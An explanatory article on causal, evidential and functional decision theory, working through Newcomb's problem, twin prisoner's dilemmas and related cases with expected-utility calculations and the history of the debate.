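# Functional decision theory on twins, blackmail and agents whose source code can be read

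## What do causal and evidential decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. Decision theorists have been divided between two theories since the late 1970s. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells it to choose the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent performs it, which is the act it would be most pleased to learn it was going to perform. The two theories nearly always agree in everyday choices. They disagree in a family of problems where something the agent cares about is correlated with its choice but not caused by it.

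Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). It tells an agent to choose the output of its decision function that would give the best outcome, rather than to evaluate only the physical act. The decision function is the mathematical function from beliefs, goals and observations to an action that the agent's deliberation computes. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit in California, and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein later joined Soares in defending the theory. All three hold that FDT improves on both CDT and EDT. Assessing that claim requires knowing exactly what the two older theories recommend, and in particular what "if" means in each.

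### Expected utility and dominance

Utility measures how much an agent wants an outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares express it in dollars, so their agents value $2,000 exactly twice as much as $1,000. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $50 has an expected utility of $5.

An act can change the probabilities of outcomes, so the agent must weight each outcome by the probability it would have if the agent performed that act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who overlooks this. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study.

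The student's argument uses dominance reasoning, which is a respectable form of argument. One option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, with a specified set of facts held fixed. An agent who finds an option that dominates all the others seems to need no probabilities to choose it. The student's mistake was to hold fixed whether he would pass, which studying affects. Theories of choice disagree about which facts an agent may hold fixed, and what they recommend in the case of the twin will depend on that disagreement.

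### Two meanings of "if"

Probability theory supplies one meaning ready-made. The conditional probability of S given A, in symbols P(S | A), is the probability that S and A are both true divided by the probability that A is true. In plainer terms, one takes all the possibilities in which A holds and asks in what share of them, by weight, S holds as well. EDT uses this "if":

EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*o* | *x*, *a*) × U(*o*).

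Here *o* is a possible outcome, U(*o*) is its utility, *x* is whatever the agent has observed, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. To follow the rule, the agent considers each act *a* and works out how likely each outcome would be if it learned that it was doing *a*, given everything else it has observed. It multiplies each likelihood by the utility of the outcome and adds up the results. It then does the act with the highest total.

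EDT's formula divides by the probability of an act, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. An EDT agent who is already certain that she will not do something therefore cannot evaluate doing it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who take this point from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, add that an EDT agent with sufficiently extreme beliefs about her own conduct will do whatever she was certain she would do, no matter what she knows about the world. The calculations below assume that the agent gives each act a nonzero probability.

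Causal decision theorists think conditional probability is the wrong way to work out what would happen if an agent made a given choice. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and give the example of an agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Anyone who learned that she had picked up the $1 bill would suspect she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. Conditional probability reflects that inference. But taking the $1 bill would not make such a man appear, so she would end up with less money.

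To get at this second "if", CDT needs to know what causes what. There are several ways to put that information into the theory, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's is among the easiest to state. The agent's model of the world has two parts, a probability distribution over a set of variables and a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. An intervention sets one variable to a value, follows the arrows outward from it, and updates only what lies downstream. Every other variable keeps the probability it already had. Pearl's symbol for the operation is *do*, and with it the causal rule takes almost the same shape as the evidential one:

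CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest value of Σ P(*o* | *x*, *do*(*a*)) × U(*o*).

Causal decision theory tells an agent to evaluate each possible act *a* by setting its act to *a* in its model of the world and holding fixed everything that the act does not cause. The agent then multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total.

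Causal and evidential decision theory differ by one operator. In 1999, the philosopher James Joyce proved a general theorem that covers both. He took it to show that the two camps agree on how to value prospects and disagree only about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its acts. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this result when they present FDT, since it lets them offer a third standpoint and keep the rest of the framework.

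### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled box B if the prediction was that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Nothing she does now will change the contents.

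| | Box B is full (predictor expected one box) | Box B is empty (predictor expected two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent asks how likely box B is to be full given each act. If she takes only box B, the predictor very probably foresaw it, so the probability of a full box is 0.99. If she takes both, it is 0.01. Her two totals are:

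Only box B: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point mistakenly print $999,000 for the first figure, but the $990,000 they give a little later is right.) With these payoffs, an EDT agent takes one box whenever she thinks the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

A CDT agent intervenes on her act. In her causal graph, her predisposition is a cause both of her act and of the prediction, and the prediction settles what is in box B. No arrow runs from the act to the box. When she sets her act to "one box", therefore, the probability that box B is full does not move, and it does not move when she sets her act to "two boxes" either. Call that probability *p*. Her totals are:

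Only box B: *p* × $1,000,000

Both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The second total is $1,000 higher for every value of *p*, so she can choose without knowing *p*. With the contents of the box held fixed, taking both boxes dominates taking one, so she takes both.

A CDT agent can foresee that a predictor who follows her reasoning will expect her to take both boxes. She should therefore think *p*, the probability that box B contains the $1 million, is close to zero, and she will usually leave with $1,000. CDT agents average $11,000 against such a predictor, while EDT agents average $990,000. She still takes both boxes, because at the moment of choice they hold $1,000 more than box B alone. An FDT agent takes only box B, as an EDT agent does, but for a different reason.

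### When the theories part

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the two formulas give the same answer if an agent's act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. Learning that one has done *a* then leads to the same probabilities as intervening to do *a*. The student's studying is evidence of passing because it helps him to pass, so he should study under both theories if passing matters enough to him.

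Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree only when something correlates with the act but isn't caused by it. Such correlations are fairly common. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, though the first toss doesn't influence the second. For the theories to disagree, the correlation must also involve something the agent cares about and be strong enough to outweigh the other stakes. In Newcomb's problem, a very weak correlation is enough because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

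The agent's choice correlates with the prediction because the predictor studied her beforehand. The same traits that lead her to take one box led the predictor to expect that she would.

A twin can take the place of Newcomb's predictor without forecasting anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, two isolated people each choose between cooperating and defecting. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, redescribed the choice using boxes. Each prisoner may take a transparent box containing $1,000. If he declines, he gets nothing for it, but his partner receives a million dollars in an opaque box. As in Newcomb's problem, each prisoner can take a sure thousand, and whether he gets the million depends on someone else. If his partner is a psychological twin who thinks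 just as he does, his own choice is excellent evidence of his partner's choice but has no effect on it. EDT and CDT can disagree even when the two prisoners are only roughly alike. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example with ordinary prison terms and a partner whom the agent thinks 80% likely to make the same choice. EDT recommends keeping silent, and CDT recommends confessing.

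The same structure arises when one program can read another's source code. Suppose an agent is a computer program, and a second program receives a copy of its code and runs it, or proves something about it, before choosing its own move. The second program's move will then vary with the agent's, even though the agent's act sends it no signal, because both moves result from the same code. For a causal decision theorist this is Newcomb's problem again, because the second program has already read the code and the agent's act comes too late to change what it found.

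The agent's choice must also remain correlated with the prediction given what she already knows about herself. Ellery Eells, a philosopher who defended EDT in the 1980s, used this to argue that EDT recommends taking both boxes. If her beliefs and desires produce both her choice and the prediction, and she knows by introspection what they are, then her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. His critics reply that she may know her beliefs and desires without knowing which choice they will lead to. The predictor may know more about that than she does, in which case her choice does give her further evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares use the standard form of EDT, which recommends taking one box.

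### From Nozick to the present dispute

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. In Nozick's version, a being predicts the agent's choice and is "almost certainly" right. Nozick saw a conflict between two principles that decision theorists had been comfortable using together. Maximizing expected utility, which at the time meant using conditional probabilities, favours taking one box, while dominance favours taking two.

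In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested removing the clash by replacing the probability of an outcome given an act with the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do this, that would happen". Since the agent's act has no influence on the prediction, "if I took one box, the box would be full" is exactly as probable as "if I took two boxes, the box would be full". Expected utility then agrees with dominance. Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed the idea in print in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* and separated the two theories. They distinguished an act's value as news from its efficacy in getting the agent what she wants, and argued that efficacy is the genuine expected utility.

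In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis gave his own version of the theory, which does not use probabilities of conditionals. The agent instead assigns probabilities to "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She works out how good an act would be under each hypothesis, then averages the results, weighting each hypothesis by the same probability whichever act she is considering. In Newcomb's problem, the two hypotheses that matter are that box B is full whatever she does and that it is empty whatever she does. The first has the probability *p* used in the calculation above. Lewis granted that the non-causal theory was simpler and more elegant, but objected that it recommends an irrational policy of "managing the news" in Newcomb problems.

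Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% favoured one box, and 31% gave some other answer. Specialists were less divided. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks down the same data by field, 73% of the 48 decision theorists chose two boxes and 21% chose one. That sample is small, and the majority may partly reflect who goes into the field.

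One-boxers argue that people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, and the agent wants only money. Two-boxers reply that the one-boxers were lucky in what the predictor offered them, and that each of them, choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, took the smaller sum. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than the people in economy but did not get rich by flying business class. The book also imagines a friend who has seen inside the box. She will advise taking both boxes whether it is full or empty, so the agent knows her advice without having to ask. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some causal theorists concede that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box if the chance comes before the prediction, but hold that it is still irrational to take one box when the time comes.

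Each theory also faces cases that its critics consider fatal. Critics of EDT cite the smoking lesion, in which an agent gives up a harmless pleasure because it is a symptom of disease, and a sequel to Newcomb's problem that goes back to Brian Skyrms. In the sequel, before the agent chooses, somebody threatens to show her what is in box B unless she pays $100,000. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, because her choice can no longer give her good news about them. She therefore expects $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 minus the fee if she doesn't. An EDT agent pays the fee to avoid looking, even though paying cannot change what is in the box.

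Critics of CDT cite Death in Damascus as well as Newcomb's problem. A man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow and, being an excellent predictor, has already chosen the city where it expects him to be. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes confident that Death is waiting there, and CDT recommends Damascus because his going to Aleppo would not cause Death to be there. If he leans towards Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo for the same reason. Whichever city he settles on, CDT implies that he would do better in the other.

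## How does functional decision theory choose an action?

Like CDT, functional decision theory evaluates options by intervening on a model of the world. A CDT agent sets her physical act to each option in turn and works out what the act would cause, whereas an FDT agent sets the output of her decision function and works out everything that would follow, causally or logically. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends this as a way of handling accurate predictors, whose forecasts depend on an agent's choice for logical rather than causal reasons.

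An FDT agent chooses an act by asking what would happen if her algorithm reached each possible conclusion, then acting on the conclusion that leads to the best result. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." This means considering different conclusions of the algorithm she already has, not picking a new one.

### Subjunctive dependence

Nothing the agent does in Newcomb's problem influences the prediction, so FDT needs another reason to treat the prediction as depending on her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, an onlooker can be almost certain that the other will too, even if their designs are completely different, because both are computing the same sum.

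Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two systems whose behaviour matches because both compute, or accurately represent, the same function. Two calculators given the same sum would display the same answer even if one were on the far side of the universe and its makers had worked out arithmetic for themselves. The match therefore doesn't require a common cause, such as the history that calculators on Earth share.

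Suppose, by contrast, that a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink, because neither colour depends on the other or on anything they share. An FDT agent who imagines changing one colour therefore keeps the other the same.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the calculator causally, and also subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different.

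Newcomb's predictor resembles the second calculator. She bases her prediction on some representation of the agent, which might be a mental model, a page of notes or a computer simulation. If the representation is perfect and the agent is deterministic, it always gives the same answer as the agent. Occasional mistakes weaken the link between her prediction and the agent's choice but don't remove it, just as two calculators' answers remain linked even if a faulty circuit sometimes makes one display the wrong sum.

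A prediction can depend on the agent's decision procedure even if the predictor does not run a copy of her. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the example of Death looking up the agent's location in an appointment book. If the book is reliable, it lists Damascus only if her procedure concludes that she should stay there.

However, a predictor's record of accuracy is not enough to make an FDT agent take only one box. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will take both boxes, because her decision does not affect her eye colour or the prediction based on it. In intermediate cases, a program resembles the agent's but is not an exact copy, and Levinstein and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of how similar two algorithms must be for FDT to treat their outputs as linked.

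### The procedure and its equation

An FDT agent starts with three things. The first is a probability distribution *P* that represents her beliefs. It covers mathematical facts as well as physical ones, so it contains a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336, and a variable for the output of her own decision function. She also has a graph *G*, whose arrows record what depends on what, logically as well as causally, and a record *x* of what she has observed. She then proceeds as follows:

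1. For an available action *a*, she sets the variable for her decision function's output to *a*.
2. She follows the arrows outward from that variable and recomputes whatever lies downstream. Everything else keeps the probability it had.
3. She multiplies the utility of each outcome by its new probability and adds up the results.
4. She repeats this for every other available action and performs the one with the highest total.

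Yudkowsky and Soares write the procedure as one equation:

FDT(P, G, x) := argmaxₐ E(V | *do*(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

The sign ":=" means the right-hand side defines the left. "Argmaxₐ" means the available action *a* that maximizes the expression after it. V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value, the same sum over outcomes as in the formulas for EDT and CDT. The *do* operator is Pearl's intervention, the same as in CDT.

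FDT appears on both sides of the equation. On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the action the calculation produces. Inside the *do* operator, FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) is a variable in the agent's model that stands for FDT's output when run on these beliefs, this graph and these observations. The underlining means that the variable's name includes the values of P, G and x. If *x* is 3, the name Zx̲ is Z3.

The model contains a variable whose name includes a description of the model itself. The agent doesn't need to know the variable's value, which is what she is trying to work out. She only needs to refer to the variable and try each possible value in turn, so the self-reference isn't a vicious circle. A complete self-description is also possible, because the logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938 shows how to construct programs that can refer to their own full text. Programmers use the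 same technique, known as quining, to write programs that print themselves.

The graph is harder to justify. A function has only one output for a given input, so every other output the agent imagines is logically impossible, and there is no accepted general account of how to reason from such a supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical sentence and adjusts the agent's beliefs to a scenario in which the sentence is true. With it, one could ask how probable the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Yudkowsky and Soares did not know how to define such an operator, so they assume that the agent is given a graph of the relevant dependencies.

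That fact about functions also restricts the graph. No arrow can run from a physical variable into the node for the function's output, because nothing physical can change what a function returns for fixed inputs. Levinstein and Soares apply this to a case in which a brain lesion makes people more likely to fire a gun. The lesion can determine which algorithm controls the agent's hand, or whether she does what FDT recommends at all, but it can't change what FDT recommends.

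### Newcomb's problem again

In an FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the node for her decision function to her act and to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to box B. Her act and the contents of the box together determine how much money she gets. The CDT agent's graph looks the same, except that it has a node for her predisposition in place of the decision function.

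The FDT agent first sets the function's output to "one box", which makes it certain that she takes only box B. The prediction also depends on the function's output, and the predictor is right 99% of the time, so the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. She then sets the output to "two boxes", which makes it certain that she takes both, and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.01. The EDT agent used the same probabilities, so the FDT agent gets the same expected payoffs, $990,000 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both. She therefore takes one box, but she calculated the payoffs by intervening, as a CDT agent does.

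| Theory | What the agent supposes | Chance box B is full if she takes one box | Chance box B is full if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | She learns that she performs the act | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| CDT | She sets her physical act | *p* | *p* |
| FDT | She sets her decision function's output | 0.99 | 0.01 |

FDT and EDT calculate expected utility differently, and this matters even when their results agree. Unlike an EDT agent, an FDT agent who is certain of her choice can still evaluate the alternative, because she can intervene on an option that had zero probability.

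An FDT agent who foresees that she will take one box should be 99% sure that box B is full, yet she does not change her mind and take both boxes for the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that her confidence is a belief about the actual world, whereas she chooses by comparing hypotheticals, the pictures of the world she builds to evaluate each option. To imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her decision function returning "two boxes". The prediction depends on that function, so in this hypothetical box B is probably empty. She thinks it would be a mistake to imagine a different choice while keeping a prediction that was accurate only about her actual choice, but she does not think a signal travels back in time to the predictor.

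A causal decision theorist will dispute this step, because the money is already in the box and FDT requires the agent to consider a hypothetical in which it probably isn't. The calculation assumes that the prediction depends on her decision function in a way that matters to rational choice, so it is not an independent argument for that claim.

The agent may also be unsure which graph describes her situation. Levinstein and Soares have her calculate an option's expected utility under each graph, then average these values, weighted by the probability of each graph. Suppose she can't tell whether the predictor studied her reasoning or only the colour of her eyes. Taking one box is better by $979,000 if the predictor studied her reasoning, and worse by $1,000 if it studied only her eye colour. She should therefore take one box as long as she gives the first case a probability above about 0.1%,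 even if she strongly doubts that the prediction subjunctively depends on her decision.

### Observations

FDT also treats observations differently from CDT. In CDT's formula, the agent conditions on her observation *x*. She rules out every possibility that conflicts with it, then intervenes on her act. In FDT's equation, *x* appears only in the name of the variable she intervenes on. A different observation leads her to intervene on a different node, without ruling out any possibilities.

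In ordinary cases, this doesn't change what an agent does. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which is worth $10 to her if there are clouds. Before looking outside, she gives clouds a 30% chance. She then looks and sees clouds. A CDT agent drops the clear-sky possibility and finds that taking the umbrella is better by $10. An FDT agent intervenes on the variable for what her function outputs *on seeing clouds*. That output controls her body only in the 30% of cases where there are clouds. The other cases add the same amount to the value of taking the umbrella and the value of leaving it, so taking it is better by 0.3 × $10 = $3. Both differences are positive, so both agents take the umbrella.

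The two methods can give different answers if something outside the cloudy cases depends on what she would do in them. A predictor can create this dependence by choosing what to show an agent based on how she would respond. An FDT agent may then act in a way that looks wasteful given what she has seen, such as refusing a threat when giving in would do her less harm.

One might doubt whether FDT is a new theory of choice. In an exchange published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an anonymous correspondent suggested to Soares that people's decision theories were not at fault. In the correspondent's view, people had failed to formalize problems containing very accurate predictors, and now that FDT supplied a method, game theorists could use their standard approaches. Soares disagreed, because standard game theory recommends defecting in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while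 two agents who know that they are both following FDT will cooperate. The correspondent had a point that much of FDT lies in the modelling, since the rest is an ordinary expected utility calculation once the graph and the node are settled. But the choice of node changes what the agent does, and CDT and EDT also differ from each other in this way.

### When all three theories agree

FDT joins EDT and CDT under the condition that already made those two agree, namely that the act correlates with other things only because it causes them. The decision function itself is an exception, since the act may depend on it without causing it. In such cases the three expected values are equal:

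E(V | a) = E(V | *do*(a)) = E(V | *do*(FDT(P̲, G̲) = a))

The student's decision whether to study is such a case, provided nobody has copied or predicted it. Changing the output of his decision function then changes only whether he studies and what results from that.

FDT ignores merely statistical correlations, as CDT does, but takes account of correlations that arise because somebody is computing or predicting the agent's decision function. EDT takes account of both kinds without distinguishing them. FDT can also disagree with both theories at once because of how it treats observations.

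### Actions and policies

The equation selects an action for the observation the agent has actually made. One can instead have her select a policy, a rule that fixes an action for every observation she might make, and then do whatever the rule prescribes for the observation she gets. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for an earlier theory of this type:

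EU(f) := Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here *f* is a policy, *E* is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives that history supposing she follows *f*, and U(E) is the history's utility. Before considering any input, she finds the policy *f\** with the highest total. When she receives an input X, she returns *f\**(X).

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the policy version of FDT. They use the action version in their paper because it is easier to explain and because, as far as they can tell, the choice matters only in some problems with several agents.

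An agent that selects actions can fail at a simple coordination problem. Suppose a machine copies an agent and puts one copy in a room marked 1 and the other in a room marked 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each receives $100 if they choose differently. The agent in room 1 asks what her function should output on seeing "1". If she thinks her copy is equally likely to choose A or B, each option has an expected value of $50, so she has to break the tie. If she does so by taking the first option in the alphabet, her copy will do the same, and both will choose A and get nothing.

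An agent selecting policies compares four rules. Two of them, "A in room 1, B in room 2" and its mirror image, guarantee $100 to each copy. The agent may still have to break a tie between those two, but both copies will break it the same way, which helps this time because they need to follow the same rule. The drawback is the amount of calculation, since two actions and ten possible observations already give 1,024 policies to compare.

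### Where the theory came from

Several people had proposed parts of FDT before 2017. In the 1980s the philosopher David Gauthier argued for constrained maximization. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even if she could gain by defecting when her turn comes. Gauthier thought this disposition was rational because other people can often recognise it and will then be willing to deal with her. He also held that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational, so he judged an act by the disposition behind it rather than on its own. He did not use the idea of a shared computation to explain how an agent should act when facing a twin or a predictor.

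In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) examined choice in a deterministic universe and treated minds as mechanical computations. He also devised a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the agent sees the million before she chooses.

The programmer Wei Dai proposed a decision theory in which the agent reasons about its own program. He posted it on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this work took place. Dai's agent knows its source code and considers what would follow if that code returned one output rather than another on a given input. This includes the effects on every process that runs the code or something logically equivalent to it. The theory came to be known as updateless decision theory (UDT) because the agent does not update its probabilities on the input. In Dai's original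 version, the agent chose an output for the input it received. He later changed it to choose a whole policy, and described the change as fixing a bug.

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March, shows what it means to be updateless. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid the $100 when asked. Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An updateless agent therefore pays even after learning that she has lost the toss. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents refuse then, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

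Yudkowsky had been working on his own theory, timeless decision theory (TDT). In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a reply to a question from Dai, he said in one sentence that an agent should choose as though it controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gave the full treatment. It extended Pearl's causal diagrams to represent uncertainty about what a computation will output, and it represented the agent's decision as the output of such a computation. FDT's graph comes from these diagrams. However, a TDT agent chooses an action based on its current knowledge rather than choosing a policy in advance.

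Yudkowsky also tried to answer Nozick's 1969 question to one-boxers about how Newcomb's problem differs from cases where an act is only a symptom of something bad. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene makes people both chew gum and die of throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers die. A causal decision theorist who could bind himself in advance would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill it. He would have no reason to commit to avoiding gum, because that would not change whether he has the gene. Yudkowsky argued that the two problems therefore differ in structure even by CDT's standards. This makes it plausible that predictions deserve separate treatment, though causal theorists who already favour committing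 beforehand can accept the argument and still take both boxes.

Two academic philosophers arrived at related views. In a 2010 paper on binding, Christopher Meacham explored the idea that an agent should act as she would have wanted to bind herself to, whether or not she ever had the chance. This resembles Dai's choice of a policy from prior beliefs, but it doesn't refer to source code. In 2012 Wolfgang Spohn argued that causal decision theorists should take one box after all. In his account, the agent's causal model includes her own decision situation as a cause of both her act and the prediction. Levinstein and Soares call this a very non-standard version of CDT.

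*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), a MIRI paper, identified policy selection and logical counterfactuals as recent insights that pointed towards promising research. FDT kept TDT's practice of putting a computation into a causal graph and, like UDT, did not condition on observations. FDT has since replaced TDT, according to LessWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*.

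## Why cooperate with a twin you cannot influence?

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The two are in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and cares only about her own payoff. Both know that they reason the same way, from the same considerations. The table shows the agent's payoffs, and the twin's payoffs are symmetric.

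| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent sets her physical act to each option in turn. Nothing in the other room lies downstream of her act, so the probability that her twin cooperates, *q*, stays the same:

Cooperate: *q* × $1,000,000

Defect: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

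Defecting is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so she defects. Her twin reasons identically, and they leave with $1,000 each.

An EDT agent cooperates because she treats her own choice as evidence about her twin's. If she learned that she was going to cooperate, she would conclude that her twin was too, and would expect $1,000,000. If she learned that she was going to defect, she would expect only $1,000.

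An FDT agent also cooperates, but she decides by intervening on the node for her decision function. In her graph, arrows run from that node to her own act and to her twin's. Setting the node to "cooperate" makes both of them cooperate, which gives her $1,000,000. Setting it to "defect" makes both defect, which gives her $1,000. She is as selfish as the CDT agent and has the same beliefs about what her act can cause.

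### Two Newcomb problems side by side

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is a pair of Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version with boxes, taking the thousand counts as defecting, and the payoffs are the ones in the table. Neither the prisoner nor the agent in Newcomb's problem can causally affect whether they get the million. The only apparent difference is that the prisoner's million depends on what his partner does, while the agent's depends on a prediction.

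Lewis removed this difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, because all that matters is that the agent can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process whose outcome would justify one. One such process is to simulate the agent by putting a replica of her in a replica of her predicament and seeing whether it takes the thousand. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, and for each prisoner that is the other prisoner.

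Lewis concluded that people who take one box because the predictor is reliable hold the same opinion as people who cooperate because their partner is like-minded. He disagreed with both, and thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners are and however certain they are of deciding alike. His argument makes it hard to take one box and still defect against a twin, but it doesn't settle which choice is right.

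### How alike must the twins be?

Real partners are seldom exact twins. Let *s* be the probability that the other player computes the same function as the agent. If she doesn't, suppose she acts independently and cooperates with probability *q*. An FDT agent then calculates:

Cooperate: *s* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *s*) × *q* × $1,000,000

Defect: *s* × $1,000 + (1 − *s*) × (*q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000) = $1,000 + (1 − *s*) × *q* × $1,000,000

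The terms containing *q* are the same in both lines and cancel. Cooperating is better by *s* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the agent should cooperate whenever *s* is greater than 0.001. She gives up a sure $1,000 for a chance *s* of bringing about, in FDT's sense, her partner's cooperation, which is worth $1,000,000 to her.

The same threshold can be expressed as how often the players' moves match. If independent players cooperate half the time, they match the agent's move half the time, so the overall chance of a match is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = (1 + *s*)/2. When *s* is 0.1%, this is 50.05%.

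An EDT agent also takes one box in Newcomb's problem above that accuracy, and Lewis derived the threshold for both problems. He averaged the probability that the replica matches the agent given that she takes the thousand and the probability that it matches her given that she doesn't. The evidential and causal theories disagree when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Below that level, both recommend defecting.

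Lewis took the average because two players' moves can match often even when they are independent. If an agent usually cooperates and her partner independently cooperates 90% of the time, their moves will often match only because cooperation is common. Her partner would be just as likely to cooperate if she defected, so no theory would tell her to give up the $1,000.

The threshold is so low because the payoffs are so lopsided. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, describes a twin dilemma with more ordinary stakes. Twinky and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Assume that each year is equally bad and that an independent partner is equally likely to confess or stay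 silent. Twinky's expected sentences are:

Stay silent: *s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 5.5 years

Confess: *s* × 5 + (1 − *s*) × 2.5 years

Silence gives the shorter expected sentence only if *s* is above 3/7, or about 43%. This threshold now also depends on how independent partners behave, because confessing saves Twinky one year if her partner is silent and five if her partner confesses. *s* must exceed about 56% if independent partners always confess, but only 20% if they always stay silent. With these stakes, an FDT agent stays silent only if its partner is quite likely to be computing the same function.

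### The source of the match

In these calculations, EDT and FDT have the same threshold because every match beyond chance comes from a shared computation. Their thresholds differ when the matches have another source.

Suppose the organisers of the game test the players' temperaments, then pair cautious people with each other and rash people with each other. Cautious people usually cooperate and rash people usually defect. The agent doesn't know her own temperament, and no partner she could meet computes her decision function. She thinks her partner is 80% likely to cooperate if she cooperates, and 20% likely if she defects. If she follows EDT, she expects $800,000 from cooperating and $201,000 from defecting, so she cooperates.

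An FDT agent defects when facing the same statistics. The output of her decision function determines her own move, but it doesn't affect whom the organisers put in the other room or what that person decides. She treats the correlation like the one between two calculators that both happen to be pink. She therefore keeps the probability of her partner's cooperation fixed, as a CDT agent would, and takes the extra $1,000.

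An EDT agent who discovers her temperament will defect too, since her choice then gives her no further evidence about her partner. The disagreement therefore requires some ignorance on her part, but it still shows how the theories differ. An EDT agent needs to know how much her choice would reveal about her partner's move, given everything else she knows, while an FDT agent also needs to know why it would reveal anything.

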